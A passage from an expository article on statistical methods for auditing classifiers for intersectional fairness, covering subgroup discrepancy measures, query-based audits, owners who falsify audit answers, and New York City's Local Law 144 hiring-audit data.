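When data are scarce, an auditor can also estimate a small group's rate partly from similar groups. Suppose the records contain eight members of an intersection, two of whom were approved. A statistical model fitted to the other groups predicts an approval rate of 60%, and the auditor gives this prediction the weight of 20 people. The pooled estimate is (2 + 12)/(8 + 20), or 50%, instead of the raw 25%. One more approval among the eight would raise the raw rate by 12.5 percentage points but the pooled estimate by only 3.6.

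Foulds's Bayesian models of intersectional fairness use this principle. According to Himmelreich and colleagues, such models can measure fairness more accurately than raw rates but don't support the same statistical and ethical analysis as a confidence interval.

Pooling also assumes that related groups fare similarly, which is false in the gerrymandering example. A model that adds the effects of race and sex predicts 50% for everyone in that example, as GerryFair's regression does. If the records contain eight Black women, all of whom were refused, the pooled estimate is (0 + 10)/(8 + 20), or 36%, although the true rate is zero. The error shrinks toward zero as the group's own data accumulate, but an auditor with that much data doesn't need to pool.

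### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Instead of estimating a rate for each group, an auditor can compare the approved people with the refused people. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, define the distance between two populations μ and ν as

MSD(μ, ν) = max over conjunctions S of |μ(S) − ν(S)|,

where μ(S) is the share of the first population that belongs to S. In the gerrymandering example, Black women are none of the approved people and half of the refused ones, so the discrepancy is 0.5. The populations can also be a training set and a census, in which case the result is the group that the training set represents worst.

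Many other distances between populations need a sample that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Total variation, for example, adds up the differences over all full intersections, so it accumulates the sampling error of each one. The discrepancy uses only the largest difference. With N people from each population, the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by at most

4·√( (2p + ln(2/δ)) / (2N) )

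with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where p is the number of yes-or-no attributes. For ten attributes, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, N is about 78,000. For twenty attributes it is about 142,000. The constants are loose, and a direct calculation with Hoeffding's inequality gives about 12,300 for ten attributes.

This efficiency has the same drawback as size weighting. Němeček and colleagues proved that, for a given classifier, the discrepancy between approved and refused people is a rescaled α·β. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants but refuses everyone in a group with 0.1% of the population. That group makes up none of the approved people and 0.2% of the refused ones, so its discrepancy is only 0.002. With an error of 0.05, the auditor can't distinguish this from zero. Under the theorem, reducing the error to 0.001 would take 195 million people from each population.

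The measure is therefore useful for finding large groups with moderate disparities and medium-sized groups with severe ones. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a Python toolkit, searches for the group with the largest discrepancy and can also test whether a particular group's discrepancy is within a chosen tolerance.

### Audits by query

An auditor who can submit inputs to a classifier can test a rare group without waiting for its members to apply. Measuring one group's approval rate within 5 points takes 738 queries, whether the group is half the population or 0.1% of it. The auditor still needs realistic profiles of the group's members, but the profiles don't have to include decisions or outcomes to audit demographic parity.

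Choosing the inputs helps much less when the auditor wants to cover every group. Ten binary attributes produce 1,024 full intersections, and a guarantee that holds for all of them at once requires about 2,120 queries for each, or 2.2 million in total. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to reduce this number by sending only informative queries. They measure unfairness as the largest difference in approval rates between any two of k non-overlapping groups.

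Each query in this method contains one person from each group, and the model's owner returns only the differences between the decisions. With two groups, the response is 1 if the classifier approves only the first person, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it makes the same decision for both. The average response equals the difference between the groups' approval rates, regardless of how the auditor pairs people.

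The k-ALeBi algorithm starts with every pattern of responses that a classifier in a known family H could produce. It draws queries at random and sends one only if the remaining patterns contain different responses to it. After each response, it discards the patterns that don't match. At the end, it picks any remaining pattern and calculates the groups' disparities from it.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen pattern is wrong on at most a share ε of random queries, so the gap it implies between two groups is off by at most 2ε. The number of queries needed depends on the multi-star number, s. This is the largest number of queries for which H contains a baseline pattern and, for each query, another pattern that differs from the baseline on that query and none of the others. An auditor would have to send every one of these queries to rule out all the alternatives to the baseline.

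If s is finite, the upper bound on the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε once ε is small. Halving the error then adds a fixed number of queries to the bound, whereas it quadruples the random sample needed to estimate each group's rate. The lower bound is roughly the smaller of s and 1/(2ε), so any auditor needs many queries to learn the pattern when both are large.

The guarantee requires the owner's classifier to belong to H, and an outside auditor may be unable to tell whether it does. It also requires that the groups not overlap. To cover the full intersections of ten attributes, each query would have to contain 1,024 people.

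Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS, German Credit and Student, with linear models, random forests and small neural networks. After 1,000 queries, its error was generally much smaller than that of two simpler methods. One estimated each group's approval rate directly. The other tried to reconstruct the owner's model and had almost no error when it succeeded. For linear models and two groups, they compared k-ALeBi with an earlier active auditing method. On COMPAS, the errors were about 0.00002 and 0.00005, a difference too small to matter in an audit.

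The method can also locate a disparity by averaging the responses among people with particular features. On COMPAS, the racial disparity was larger among people with several arrests, though this doesn't show that the arrests caused the disparity.

Ajarra and Basu present the restricted responses as a way to protect the owner's model from copying. They prove that finding a small set of queries that would identify the model is NP-complete, and in their tests the auditor learned less about the model this way than by reconstructing it. But if any two people in a query get different decisions, the differences reveal everyone's decision. With four groups and independent 50% approval rates, this happens in seven out of eight queries.

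### An owner who tries to appear fair

A company has a reason to give misleading answers during an audit. Ajarra and Basu consider an owner who tracks the auditor's current estimate and falsifies responses to hide a disparity. They assume that each response is false with probability at most p, where p is below one half.

Their defence replaces each query with R similar ones and uses the most common response. The number of repetitions is

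R = 2·ln(2N/δ) / (1 − 2β)², rounded up,

where N is the number of queries that the ordinary algorithm may need. β combines p with ρ, the probability that a similar query has a different honest response, and equals p + ρ − pρ. The defence works only if β is below one half. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the cost rises steeply:

| False responses (p) | Different honest responses (ρ) | Repetitions per query |
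|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 59 |
| 40% | 0 | 530 |
| 40% | 5% | 1,082 |

The audit of 1,000 queries could therefore take over a million queries. In a test on COMPAS with a linear model and p = 0.40, the error of the protected method rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, and the owner did not hide the disparity in any of the five runs. The error of the reconstruction method rose from 0 to 0.074, and the owner hid the disparity in 20% of runs. However, this was a mild attack, since the owner corrupted only about six queries per run after filtering.

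The assumption about p also excludes the simplest way to cheat. A company could answer every query with a fair classifier and use an unfair one for real applicants. The answers would be consistent with each other, and repeating the queries would not expose the switch. To detect it, an auditor has to compare the answers with the company's actual decisions.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use certain automated hiring and promotion tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The law's implementing rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. Auditors must report selection rates and impact ratios, which the four-fifths rule also uses, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two.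 The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give its number of applicants and its selection rate, and explain the omission. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants in 14 combined categories. The 2% threshold is about 51 people, so an auditor could omit the ratios for the last three categories here:

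| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Only the last of the 14 ratios is below four-fifths, so the exemption would remove the table's only warning sign. But that ratio is very weak evidence, because it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of the 17 women. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error for 17 people is 33 percentage points. The rule would be more informative if it required a margin of error for every category instead of letting auditors drop the smallest.

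The rule also lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This makes the groups larger, but the combined result may not reflect any one employer well, since employers can set different cutoffs. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. Auditors often used the 2% exemption to leave out ratios for Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. Some of these data were random scores from a computer program, which are not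 evidence of how the tool treats applicants.

Few employers publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that over 98% use applicant-tracking software. The law doesn't cover all such software, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers theirs. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier search for these audits, therefore concluded that a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

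In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticized how the city handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate.

### Missing and wrong group records

In the city's worked example, the calculations leave out 250 people whom the tool assessed but whose sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked race or sex for some applicants, and several lacked it for more than half of applicants.

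To see how much this could matter, they calculated the most extreme rates possible for each group. Suppose a group has n known members, of whom s were selected, and x people have no recorded group. If all x belong to this group, its selection rate is between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

The range is 3% to 96% for the 17 Native American and Alaska Native women in the city's example, and 31% to 70% for the 385 white women. Missing records therefore limit an auditor's conclusions most when groups are small.

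Among the audits that disclosed the number of missing records, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this assumption. The assumption is extreme because the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assigned them to groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. But people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it, and the audit data can't be used to check whether they differ.

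Errors in recorded group membership can hide a disparity even when no data is missing. Suppose a lender approves 40% of minority applicants and 70% of all others, and the records assign 10% of each group to the other group. If the minority makes up 10% of applicants, half the people recorded as minority members belong to the majority, and the measured gap is about 15 percentage points instead of 30. If the minority makes up 1%, more than nine in ten of its recorded members belong to the majority, and the measured gap is about 2.5 points. Collecting more records with the same error rate doesn't correct this.

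The problem gets worse as the auditor combines more attributes. If each of ten attributes is correct for 98% of people, and the errors are independent, only about 82% of people are placed in the correct intersection of all ten.
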